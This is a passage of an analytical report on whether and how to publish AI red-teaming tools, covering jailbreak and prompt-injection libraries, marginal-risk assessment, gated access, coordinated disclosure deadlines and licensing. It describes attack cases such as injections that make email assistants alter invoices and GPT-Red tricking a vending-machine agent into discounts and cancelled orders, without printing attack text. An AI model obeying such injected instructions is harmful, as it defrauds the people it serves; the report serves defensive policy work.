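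Conventional security offers some evidence about what happens after publication. Researchers who find a software flaw often publish a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how to exploit it. CrowdStrike (2026) looked at the attacks it observed from January to June on flaws with a public proof of concept, and found that 88% of the exploitation took place within 48 hours of the code's release. A company that needs a week to install updates would have been too late for most of it.

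The figure shows how fast attackers move, but not that the code caused the attacks. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw on Monday, a researcher publishes a proof of concept on Tuesday, and attackers strike on Wednesday. The attack falls within the 48 hours even if the attackers used only Monday's announcement. CrowdStrike itself describes two Chinese groups that attacked within 24 hours of a flaw's public disclosure. Measuring the code's effect would require comparing similar flaws with and without a published proof of concept, including flaws that nobody exploited.

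Published exploit code is also often useless. After official patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared on 21 October 2026, people posted hundreds of exploits that did not work. Defenders had to check each one, and attackers presumably wasted time on them too. Automated systems like exploit_agent can use a patch to develop an exploit, so withholding exploit code protects users less than it once did.

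Attackers probably use published jailbreaks as quickly as published software exploits, because a jailbreak needs even less preparation. The argument about patches mostly does not apply to AI models, because when a developer fixes a chatbot that runs on its own servers, attackers cannot download the old and new versions and compare them. They can only send more prompts. Withholding the text of a jailbreak could therefore protect a hosted model for longer than withholding exploit code protects ordinary software, unless attackers find the jailbreak independently.

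The 88% figure should not be applied to jailbreaks. CrowdStrike can observe attacks on its customers' computers, but no outside company can similarly observe people's conversations with chatbots.

### Misuse of model-testing tools

Google reported in November that attackers had five frameworks: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. All five attack computer systems. The list doesn't include the model-testing tools garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo, but their absence is weak evidence that criminals don't use them, because Google compiled its report largely from investigations of break-ins, where such tools would seldom leave a trace.

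When someone uses a jailbreak from garak's library to write a fraudulent email, the evidence is in a chat log. The company that runs the model may have that log, but the victim sees only the email. If the person runs a downloaded model on their own computer, nobody else has the log. Even a complete log might not show that the jailbreak came from garak, because a probe's text works just as well when pasted into a chat window.

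Companies that run models could recognise a full garak scan because it sends a long series of known prompts. But a criminal looking for a working jailbreak would send the same prompts as a researcher testing the model. Any count of malicious garak scans, much like the counts of ARTEX servers, would therefore depend on guesses about who the users were.

Attacks on other people's AI agents would be easier to trace to published tools than jailbreaks would. A prompt injection has to reach the victim's agent through an email, a document or a web page, so the victim may still have the text and can compare it with public attack libraries. If investigators examined many such attacks and found no text from a public library, that would be more informative than the lack of reports about jailbreaks, although attackers could have reworded a published injection.

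The ARTEX cases offer a hint about the demand for jailbreaks. In the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice. The reasons it gave included their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". If a model cooperates when told that the work is an authorised test, an attacker has little use for a library of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may be more useful to people who want to misuse a more restrictive model, or who want help with something that has no innocent description.

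ARTEX's history is only a partial guide to what would happen with a model-testing tool. As with ARTEX, copies of a popular scanner would survive its withdrawal, and attackers would probably take whatever saved them work. But ARTEX combines the skills of several specialists, which a beginner would need years to learn, while most scanner probes contain a piece of text or a simple way of disguising one. The comparison is closer for a trained attack model such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, which finds new attacks by itself.

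Model developers are best placed to improve the evidence. They could check whether prompts from accounts they closed for fraud or hacking match public probes, and compare the dates. If criminals were already using a jailbreak before garak or PyRIT included it, publishing it there probably added little. If they started using it within days of its release and had not used anything similar before, the library probably helped them.

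## Assessing a tool before release

A new tool has no record of misuse, so a maintainer deciding whether to publish it has to estimate the consequences. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for a similar decision, whether to let anyone download an AI model. The method builds on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

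The framework by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the release would add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to check seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six analyses showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the analyses were wrong.

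The framework needs two additions before it fits red-team tools. First, the assessor has to list the tool's parts, because the maintainer can publish them separately. Second, the assessor has to estimate the benefits of release, because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or consider the harm of not releasing. An assessor who counted only the harm from releasing a defensive tool would nearly always recommend withholding it.

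With these additions, the procedure is:

1. List the tool's components.
2. Name the threat.
3. Find out what attackers already have.
4. Find out which defences exist and how easily defenders could add more.
5. Estimate the marginal risk.
6. Estimate the defenders' gain.
7. Record the uncertainty and who decides.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines also written for models, adds detail to several of these steps. This second draft puts more emphasis on marginal risk and adds an appendix on cyberattacks, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

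### The steps applied to an invented tool

A hypothetical company has built a scanner for AI assistants that read email. The scanner has code that runs the tests, a judge, and a library of 200 prompt injections. The company also has logs of which injections worked against three commercial assistants.

For each component, the assessor notes what a stranger could do with it alone and combined with the others. The code contains no attacks, but the injections can be used without changes, and an attacker could learn from the logs which injections to send to which product.

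NIST's "threat profile" is a useful format for the second step. It names the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks that the release would make easier, and the harm itself. A fraudster who wants to divert a company's payments must find one whose assistant reads outside email, write an injection that works, get it past the spam filter, make the assistant alter an invoice, and collect the money. The library helps mainly with writing the injection. If the fraudster's main difficulty is collecting the money, the release may add little harm. NIST notes that a criminal group and a state might use the same capability differently, so each needs its own profile.

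The assessor then searches public tools, research papers and criminal forums for the same attacks. Suppose 150 of the 200 injections are already public. Publishing those again mostly saves attackers the trouble of collecting them, so the assessment can concentrate on the other 50. Kapoor and colleagues, writing for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, call an MIT study a cautionary tale because it did not compare the risk from open models with the risk from closed models or web search.

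Existing defences against the fraudster include spam filters, limits on what the assistant may do, and a rule that a person confirms every change of bank details by phone. The assessor should also ask what defences the assistants' developers could add after publication, and how long that would take. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a separate step because new attacks often lead to better defences. They also warn against assuming that a restricted release is safe. If the company plans to give the library only to vetted testers, the assessor has to consider how well the vetting works.

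### Measuring the marginal risk

NIST distinguishes three ways in which a new capability can increase harm. Each attacker may attempt more attacks, a larger share may succeed, or more people may become attackers. In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the harm rises by 25%. NIST cautions that this is a simplification. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would make the increase smaller, or the time saved may attract new attackers, which would make it larger.

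An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how often two AI models could exploit known software flaws with and without a proof of concept, keeping everything else the same. When the proof of concept was already close to a finished attack, it raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. Both models also used far fewer tokens (units of text) when they had the code, so publishing it could save even the stronger attacker work.

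A maintainer could test an attack library in a similar way, by giving two groups of testers the same target and the same number of hours, but only one group the library. The result would apply only to attackers like the testers. If the testers are the company's own security staff, who can write injections themselves, the library will seem to add little, although a beginner might gain a lot from it. NIST advises assessors to compare the testers' skill, time and resources with those of the real attackers, and to compensate for any gap.

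*Public Safety*, part of a report on open models by the US government agency NTIA, similarly described the marginal risk for cyberattacks generally as unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attackers' existing abilities. It added that attackers may not bother to replace methods that already work.

### Estimating the gain and recording the decision

The benefit to defenders should also be measured against existing tools. If a company can already find most of its assistant's weaknesses with garak, the new scanner's benefit is limited to the remaining weaknesses it finds and any time it saves. Downloads are a poor measure of this benefit, since many people who download a tool never run it, and some who run it never fix anything. Interviews with a few likely users would probably be more informative.

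Finally, the assessor should write down a range for each estimate, the evidence behind it, and what would change it. NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks. One reason to leave a margin is that attackers will have more time with the tool than the assessor had.

The record should also name the person who makes the decision and anyone who can overrule it. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release the weights of an advanced model, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A maintainer of a red-team tool will therefore usually have to set her own limit, and should do so before she sees the result.

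### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 400 defending teams would use the email scanner and that each would gain $5,000, for a total of $2 million. Another 20 people would use it for attacks. Each of them currently causes an expected $240,000 of harm, and the tool would increase this by 25%, as in NIST's example. That adds $60,000 of harm per attacker, or $1.2 million in total, so full release would have a net gain of $0.8 million.

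The company could instead withhold part of the attack library. This would cut the defenders' gain by 25%, to $1.5 million, and the added harm by 70%, to $0.36 million. The net gain would be $1.14 million, so partial release is the better choice.

Now suppose that full release also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $5 billion disaster. For rare events, NIST suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood, which gives an expected loss of $5 million here. Partial release again cuts the expected loss by 70%, to $1.5 million.

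| Millions of dollars | Full release | Partial release | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders' gain | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Ordinary added harm | −1.20 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Net result without the disaster | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Expected loss from the disaster | −5.00 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Net result with the disaster | −4.20 | −0.36 | 0 |

With the disaster included, the company does best by keeping the tool internal. That option scores zero because the comparison leaves out the benefit of using the scanner on the company's own products, which the company gets in all three cases. The score also assumes that nobody steals or leaks the tool.

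### Which inputs drive the result

The probability of the disaster matters most. Full release is better than keeping the tool internal only if that probability is below 0.016% (1 in 6,250). Partial release is better than keeping it internal if the probability is below 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300). An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% would therefore keep the tool internal, while one who puts it at 0.01% would publish most of it.

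Past releases can't easily show which expert is right. If each of 1,000 similar releases independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, there would be about a 37% chance of no disaster (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). There have been far fewer releases than that, and the tools and the models they attack keep changing. NIST suggests combining independent estimates from several experts or using past attacks as case studies. Both are better than one person's guess, but the experts may all be relying on the same few cases.

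The assessor should include the disaster even though nobody knows its probability, since leaving it out treats that probability as zero. But if any imaginable disaster were enough to stop a release, nobody would ever publish a tool. The assessor should therefore ask for a threat profile that explains how this particular scanner could lead to a $5 billion loss. For example, an attacker could exploit an assistant used by thousands of companies at all of them before the developer can respond. The assessor should also consider disasters that the release might prevent. If defenders using the full scanner had a 0.1% chance of averting an equally costly attack, the two terms would cancel and full release would again have a net gain of $0.8 million.

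Without the disaster, the choice between full and partial release depends largely on the number of attackers. Full release would be better with 11 or fewer, and partial release with 12 or more. Nobody can count attackers in advance, and the ARTEX server counts showed that counting them afterwards is hard too. The 70% reduction is also uncertain. Partial release beats full release only if withholding the attacks prevents more than about 42% of the ordinary harm, and it may prevent less if attackers soon find the same attacks themselves.

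### How assessments go wrong

Authors who review their own tools know them best, but they usually want to publish them and may not think of misuses outside their own field. Even reviewers without this conflict often disagree, which a single review cannot reveal. Saebo and colleagues gave three security experts detailed instructions and had them rate, on a four-point scale, how close each proof of concept was to a working attack. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and in about 18% of comparisons they disagreed about whether the code belonged in the safer or the riskier half of the scale.

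Another mistake is to give the whole tool one rating. If the company rates the email scanner "low risk" because most of its injections are already public, it may publish the logs that expose three unrepaired products. If it rates the scanner "high risk" because of the logs, it will withhold code that contains no attacks and could help defenders. Broad threat categories cause a similar problem. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump together different cyber risks, such as finding software flaws and writing malware, although each needs its own analysis.

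An assessment can also become outdated. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with such models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By the autumn of 2026, attackers were running ARTEX on DeepSeek's models. Saebo and colleagues found that the three open models they tested rarely refused risky requests and completed 59% to 64% of those whose results the researchers could check. The 2024 judgment may have been right at the time, but its assumptions need to be checked again before anyone relies on it now.

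A red-team tool's rating can change even if its code doesn't. An injection that makes a chatbot write nonsense is a nuisance, but the same injection could cause a theft once the chatbot can make payments. The maintainer should therefore repeat the assessment when the target models gain new abilities, when someone reports misuse, and before each release that adds attacks. The risk can also fall if the developers of the three assistants repair the flaws, and the company may then be able to publish injections it previously withheld.

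### What an independent reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer needs access to the tool, including any parts the maintainer plans to withhold, because a summary may leave out the most dangerous probe. She should ask for the threat profiles, including those the assessor considered and rejected, and for a dated record of the search for existing attacks. She can then repeat part of the search. If she finds injections on a public website that the assessment listed as new, the assessment has overestimated the marginal risk.

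She should also ask for an editable version of the calculation, with a low and a high value for every input. In the email example, she would find that lowering the disaster's probability from 0.1% to 0.01% reverses the recommendation. The maintainer should report this to whoever makes the decision, along with the final figure.

If the maintainer has released tools before, the reviewer should compare the earlier predictions with what happened. NIST recommends a similar check using models that are already deployed. A maintainer who predicted that 400 teams would use the last tool for defense, but can identify only 30, has probably overestimated the new tool's benefit too, though some teams may have used the last one without telling the maintainer.

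The reviewer should find out who pays her, whether the maintainer can suppress her report, and whether whoever decides on release must answer her objections in writing. Parts of the report may be too sensitive to publish. NIST suggests that organisations in this position could still publish their methods, data sources or open questions. Outsiders could then challenge the report's assumptions without seeing the attacks.

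## Choosing what to publish, to whom and when

A maintainer who has assessed a tool part by part will often want to publish some parts and keep others back. She can withhold some of the attacks, publish them later, give them only to people she has vetted, or run the tests herself for customers who never receive the attacks. She can also combine these options, and Mozilla's 0DIN team uses most of them for a single scanner.

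### Publishing all or most of a tool

If a maintainer publishes everything, anyone can check the judge, repeat the results and keep the tool going after its maker loses interest. But attackers get each attack on the same day as defenders. Nothing is left to leak, except perhaps the logs of tests on real products.

A publisher can withhold part of its attack library and still keep many of these benefits. When 0DIN open-sourced its scanner in March 2026, Mozilla released 179 community probes covering 35 families of flaws, and another six from 0DIN's bug bounty, which pays researchers for the flaws they report. According to 0DIN's *Open-Source AI Security Scanner*, the free version has no paywalled features, so customers pay mostly for the unpublished probes and for not having to run the software themselves. Outsiders can read all of the free code and run it on their own machines, but they can't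 check a success rate that 0DIN obtained with unpublished probes, or tell whether many of those probes are variations on one trick.

In a partial release, whatever the maintainer publishes about the withheld attacks can reveal them. A descriptive name may be enough to give a skilled reader the idea, and the published program may reveal more. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) present a framework that attacks a model over a long conversation, and they have made a reference implementation public. They promise not to release full transcripts that contain complete harmful answers, and they keep transcripts about weapons of mass destruction under access control. Defenders lose little from these limits, although outsiders can't compare the judge's verdicts with the answers it judged. They also promise not to distribute individual attack texts "stripped of phased orchestration", meaning without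 the program that decides when to use each one. This promise is weaker because it still allows them to publish the same texts inside the program, where anyone could read them.

### Delaying publication

0DIN keeps each new flaw confidential for 119 days after its discovery so that the model's developer can fix it, and aims to disclose it on day 120. Outsiders can examine the attack after disclosure, but until then most users of the affected model don't know about the problem.

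The delay protects them only if nobody else finds the attack first. If somebody else has a 10% chance of finding it in any given month, the chance over four months is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴, assuming the months are independent).

For ordinary software, this risk seems to be growing. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period, when everyone who knows of a flaw has agreed to stay silent. Another participant concluded that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, which probably goes too far, since duplicate reports only show what people who report flaws are finding, and attackers may be looking elsewhere. Independent groups could easily find the same jailbreaks too, especially if many researchers run the same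 red-team tool against the same model.

### Vetting the people who get access

Gated access lets a maintainer share attacks with defenders and refuse everyone else, provided she can tell them apart. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7,162 attack prompts. They describe the collection as open-source, but by the usual definition it is gated, because they give it only to applicants whose requests they have reviewed, to ensure that people use it for safety research.

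The prompts are useful to defenders. When Diao and colleagues retrained a small model partly on 2,000 of them, the success rate of the hardest prompts in the collection fell from about 70% to under 1%, and that of a different attack method fell from 45% to 19%. A developer whose application Diao and colleagues reject or never answer does not get that benefit.

Requiring people to apply for the file mainly stops those who would copy it but couldn't, or wouldn't bother to, rebuild it. It does little to stop a competent attacker, because an approved applicant can pass the file on and the paper describes the method, including the instructions for the model that writes the attacks. The paper also reports that a small, freely downloadable model could write them.

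AI companies now use the same approach for models that are good at computer security. These are general-purpose models rather than red-team tools, but they are also dual-use, and companies have the same difficulty telling defenders from attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may own the code or may want to break into someone else's system. Refusing the request hinders both kinds of user, so OpenAI decided in February to check who was asking.

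In April OpenAI added further tiers of access and let customers in the highest tiers use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, though it wanted objective criteria that defenders of all sizes could meet.

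Applicants to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for companies and security practitioners, must provide extra identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures "to prevent all potential misuse". A criminal can use a stolen identity or get hold of an honest employee's password. But because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for suspicious requests and close an account, which Diao and colleagues cannot do once they have sent out a file.

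Defenders with early access to a restricted model can benefit greatly. Mozilla credited early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with helping it find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla didn't detail their severity, and the figure doesn't show how many an openly available model would have found. Still, a small open-source project with no contacts at Anthropic could not have run the same check at the time.

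### Running the tests for others

A maintainer who offers a hosted service runs the tool herself and sends each customer the results. She can correct a faulty judge for everybody at once and cut off a customer who behaves oddly. But customers can't inspect the judge, and she holds all their results. 0DIN keeps its invited users' scans for one or six months, depending on the tier, so anyone who broke into its servers might find many companies' weak points in one place.

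Hosting a scanner doesn't fully hide its attacks, because the scanner has to send each one to the customer's system, and whoever runs that system can record it. A criminal who got an account could set up a chatbot, order a scan and save the prompts. A hosted service for unpublished attacks therefore also needs to vet its customers. 0DIN says it picks participants by hand, prefers organisations with AI systems already in use, and holds an introductory call with each.

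### Keeping a tool internal

OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). Keeping a tool internal helps attackers less than any other option, but outsiders can check almost nothing the maker says about it.

For example, outsiders can't check OpenAI's report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, because OpenAI ran the test on its own copy of the contest. OpenAI says the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. But the percentages also depend on how many attempts each side had at each scenario, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't give. OpenAI could remove some of this doubt without releasing the model, for example by letting an independent institute run it under supervision and publish the results.

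Outsiders also can't look for an internal tool's blind spots. SiliconANGLE reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in attacks hidden in images. OpenAI disclosed both limits and said that human testers would cover them. A less candid company could rely on such a tool for years without outsiders noticing what it missed.

An internal tool can still leak if somebody steals it or an employee takes it to another job. Using it on somebody else's system also exposes its attacks. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI rightly disclosed the flaws, and the operator of such a machine could have logged the attacks anyway.

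### Does selling early access help defenders?

0DIN reserves nearly 500 undisclosed probes for paying customers. The argument for this is that somebody has to pay for finding the flaws. 0DIN pays bounties to researchers and promises to credit and pay contributors to its probe library. Without pay, some researchers would stop, and a few might sell their findings to criminals. But 0DIN's announcements don't show how much of the customers' money goes to bounties, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

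Selling early warnings of attacks is unfair to defenders who can't pay, because they stay exposed. Suppose a bank and a small hospital use the same model for their email assistants, and only the bank is a customer. For up to 119 days, the bank knows about an attack and can restrict what its assistant may do, while the hospital doesn't know about it. The hospital is still no worse off than if 0DIN had told only the model's developer, and any repair the developer makes to the model protects both. The sale harms the hospital only if a customer leaks the attack or if 0DIN's commercial interest delays the fix or the disclosure.

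0DIN somewhat limits the danger of leaks by giving participants in its invitation-only programme only the oldest undisclosed flaws, 150 or 300 depending on their tier. These are the closest to disclosure, so developers have already had some time to act on them. If 500 flaws had arrived at a steady rate over 119 days, the 150 oldest would become public within about 36 days and the 300 oldest within about 71.

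However, the same figures leave it unclear whether 0DIN keeps to its 120-day deadline. To have nearly 500 undisclosed flaws that are all less than 120 days old, it would have to find about four every day, which it may do, since it runs a busy bounty programme. Otherwise, some flaws must stay undisclosed well past the deadline, and a firm deadline is the main safeguard against a seller who profits from secrets. 0DIN could settle the question by publishing the age of its undisclosed flaws.

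Free users also depend on 0DIN's goodwill after a flaw becomes public. 0DIN has committed to a timeline for disclosing flaws, but it promises to release its exclusive probes to the open-source community only "periodically". The hospital may therefore read about an attack on day 120 and still lack the packaged test for it. In *The Rocket They Built Yesterday Morning*, the blogger ppb1701 likewise calls the proprietary library that the bug bounty feeds "the part that matters".

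The security company Securin says in its *Disclosure Policy* that it never sells or licenses details of unpublished flaws to exploit brokers, governments or intelligence agencies. 0DIN's business is different because its customers are meant to be defenders, but 0DIN would be easier to trust if it published a list of the buyers it excludes.

On balance, selling early access looks defensible if the developer learns of each flaw before any customer does and the free probe comes out with the disclosure. People who don't pay then wait longer for protection but aren't permanently denied it.

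### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Anyone who finds an attack that works against a product in use should tell the product's developer before adding the attack to a public library. Not every result requires this. Shen and colleagues saw no need to notify developers of AMT-X's results, because they had combined published techniques and reported only aggregate figures. When they had earlier found specific holes in services that companies were running, they told the providers and confirmed the repairs before publishing. This distinction is sensible, although a researcher who decides for herself whether to notify the developer may favor the choice that lets her publish sooner.

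The finder first repeats the attack several times to confirm the flaw, and records the model's version, the date and the settings. She should also check that the model's answer is what it appears to be. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots. The Chinese developer DeepSeek accepted that the jailbreak was real, but replied that the "internal parameters" its model had apparently revealed were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked.

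She then tries the same attack on other models, and on products other companies built on them, to find every affected developer. Some attempts may break a provider's terms of use, so she needs to know what legal protection she has before she starts.

Reporting the flaw can be hard. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Of those that did, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. The paper also describes calls for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that would pass a report along the supply chain to everyone who uses a flawed model.

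Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found jailbreak reporting little better in August 2026. They write that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article is an opinion piece, and both writers work for organisations that do or support AI safety research, but the exclusions they describe are in the companies' own policies.

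A maintainer should read a bounty's terms before submitting an attack to it. The OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction require a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved flaws unless the company consents to disclosure. A maintainer who reports an attack this way may never be able to add it to her attack library. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 suits tool maintainers better, because it requires no non-disclosure agreement, though it pays nothing. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers.

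### Agreeing on a deadline

A disclosure deadline gives the developer time to fix a flaw while preventing indefinite delay. AI flaws have no common deadline, so maintainers mostly borrow deadlines from ordinary software. Google Project Zero (2019), Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* show the usual range. The table also includes 0DIN, which handles only AI flaws.

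| Organisation | Time to fix the flaw | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 14 more days if the developer commits to shipping a fix in that time; disclosure by day 120 at the latest |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | May publish 15 business days after first contact if the developer never responds |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | No extensions; 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw |
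| 0DIN | 119 days | Selected users get some of the attacks earlier |

VulnCheck also refuses to take part in programmes that prohibit public disclosure, which would rule out bounties with permanent non-disclosure agreements.

These deadlines came under pressure in 2026. In April, Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that his processes were "bursting at the seams" because of the number of reports. His projects already limit embargoes to 90 days. When reports arrive faster than volunteers can read them, a long embargo mostly adds time in which somebody else may find the same flaw.

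The deadlines above also assume that a developer writes a patch and customers then install it. A company that runs its own model can act much faster. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American testing body CAISI combined two ordinary software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Retraining a model to resist a whole class of attacks takes far longer. A finder could therefore agree with the developer on two dates, a near one for a filter or other stopgap and a later one for publishing the attack.

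### Retesting and publishing

When the developer announces a fix, the finder should test it with both the original attack and reworded versions, in case the developer has blocked only the original wording.

The UK AI Security Institute repeated this cycle with OpenAI from May to August 2025. It attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. But few finders will get this much cooperation. OpenAI gave the institute internal policies and models with some guardrails removed, and switched off the system that would have banned its accounts.

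The last decision is how much to publish. CERT/CC described its two jailbreaks in a few sentences each and did not print the prompts. A maintainer can do the same in an advisory and add the working probe to her library some weeks later, once users of the affected products have had time to react. She should treat adding the probe as publishing the attack, even if no advisory mentions it, because anyone can read the changes between versions of an open-source tool.

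### When one attack works on many models

The CERT/CC case also shows how awkward coordination becomes when many developers share a flaw. The first jailbreak worked on eight chatbots and the second on seven. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which the notice then listed as the maker of Grok, on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, so OpenAI had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but doesn't give a date when Microsoft was told.

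It's hard to know what the developers did with the time. According to the notice, various vendors had made statements and changed their services, but its individual entries include a statement only from DeepSeek and list the other six developers' status as "unknown".

When a flaw affects several developers' models, they should all publish on the same date, because a developer that publishes early exposes the others' customers. Ideally the finder notifies all the developers on the same day. If she later discovers another affected model, she has to either give its developer less time before publication or postpone the date, which makes the other developers' customers wait longer to learn about the flaw. Each notice also gives a company a working attack on its competitors' products and increases the number of people who could leak it.

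Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this work. It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, judge severity by a published standard, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. A small version may already be in development. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool still depends on developers' willingness to reply, which was the weak point in 2025.

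Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute also think that methods from ordinary software can help. They welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security notes that they also cautioned that a developer without sound internal processes may mishandle the reports. The position paper *Position* (2024) calls the attempt to adapt existing processes "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent counts against such a sweeping claim, but that flaw had one obvious owner and depended partly on two ordinary software bugs.

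### When no complete fix exists

Disclosure deadlines are set on the assumption that a flaw can be fully repaired, but flaws in AI models often can't be. CSET found that even partial patches for machine-learning flaws may be expensive or make the system perform worse. Google similarly says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

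If the flaw is only partly fixed by the deadline, waiting longer makes sense only if the developer can say what it will do with the extra time. Otherwise, if users can protect themselves, for example by removing an email assistant's permission to send money, the finder should at least publish a warning that tells them how. She can report how often the attack still works without including its text. If users can do nothing and no attacker seems to know the attack, publishing the full text has little benefit beyond putting pressure on the developer.

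Disclosure is harder still for downloadable models, because neither the developer nor the finder knows who is running the old version. They can't warn those operators privately, so they have to issue a public warning that attackers can also read. One option is to publish a filter that recognises the attack, then wait some time before publishing the attack itself. Operators have to install the filter quickly, because a skilled reader may be able to work out the attack from it.

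## Choosing a licence and testing whether use restrictions work

The author of a tool, or her employer, normally owns the copyright in it, and others need the owner's permission to copy, change or distribute the code, even if it is on GitHub. A copyright licence gives that permission to everyone who accepts its conditions. Someone who breaks a condition can lose the permission, and the owner can then sue for infringement, but the victim of an attack made with the tool has no claim under the licence.

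Copyright protects the human-written code in a red-team tool well, but it may not protect the parts that a model learned or generated. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and model outputs are largely not copyrightable. If they are right, someone who trains an attack model, or has a model write an attack library, may have no copyright in it to license. She would then have the most control over the code that runs the tests, which contains no attacks, and the least over the parts an attacker would most want.

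### Four families of licence

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including selling a closed-source version, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also includes a patent grant.

Share-alike licences let people use the code for any purpose but limit how they pass it on. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a modified version must give the recipients its source code under the same licence. Someone who modifies the tool but keeps it private doesn't have to share the source. The AGPL also requires that the source be offered to people who use a modified version over a network, for example through a hosted scanner. These terms are poorly suited to gated access. If a company builds secret probes into somebody else's GPL scanner and sends the result to vetted customers, each customer may lawfully publish it.

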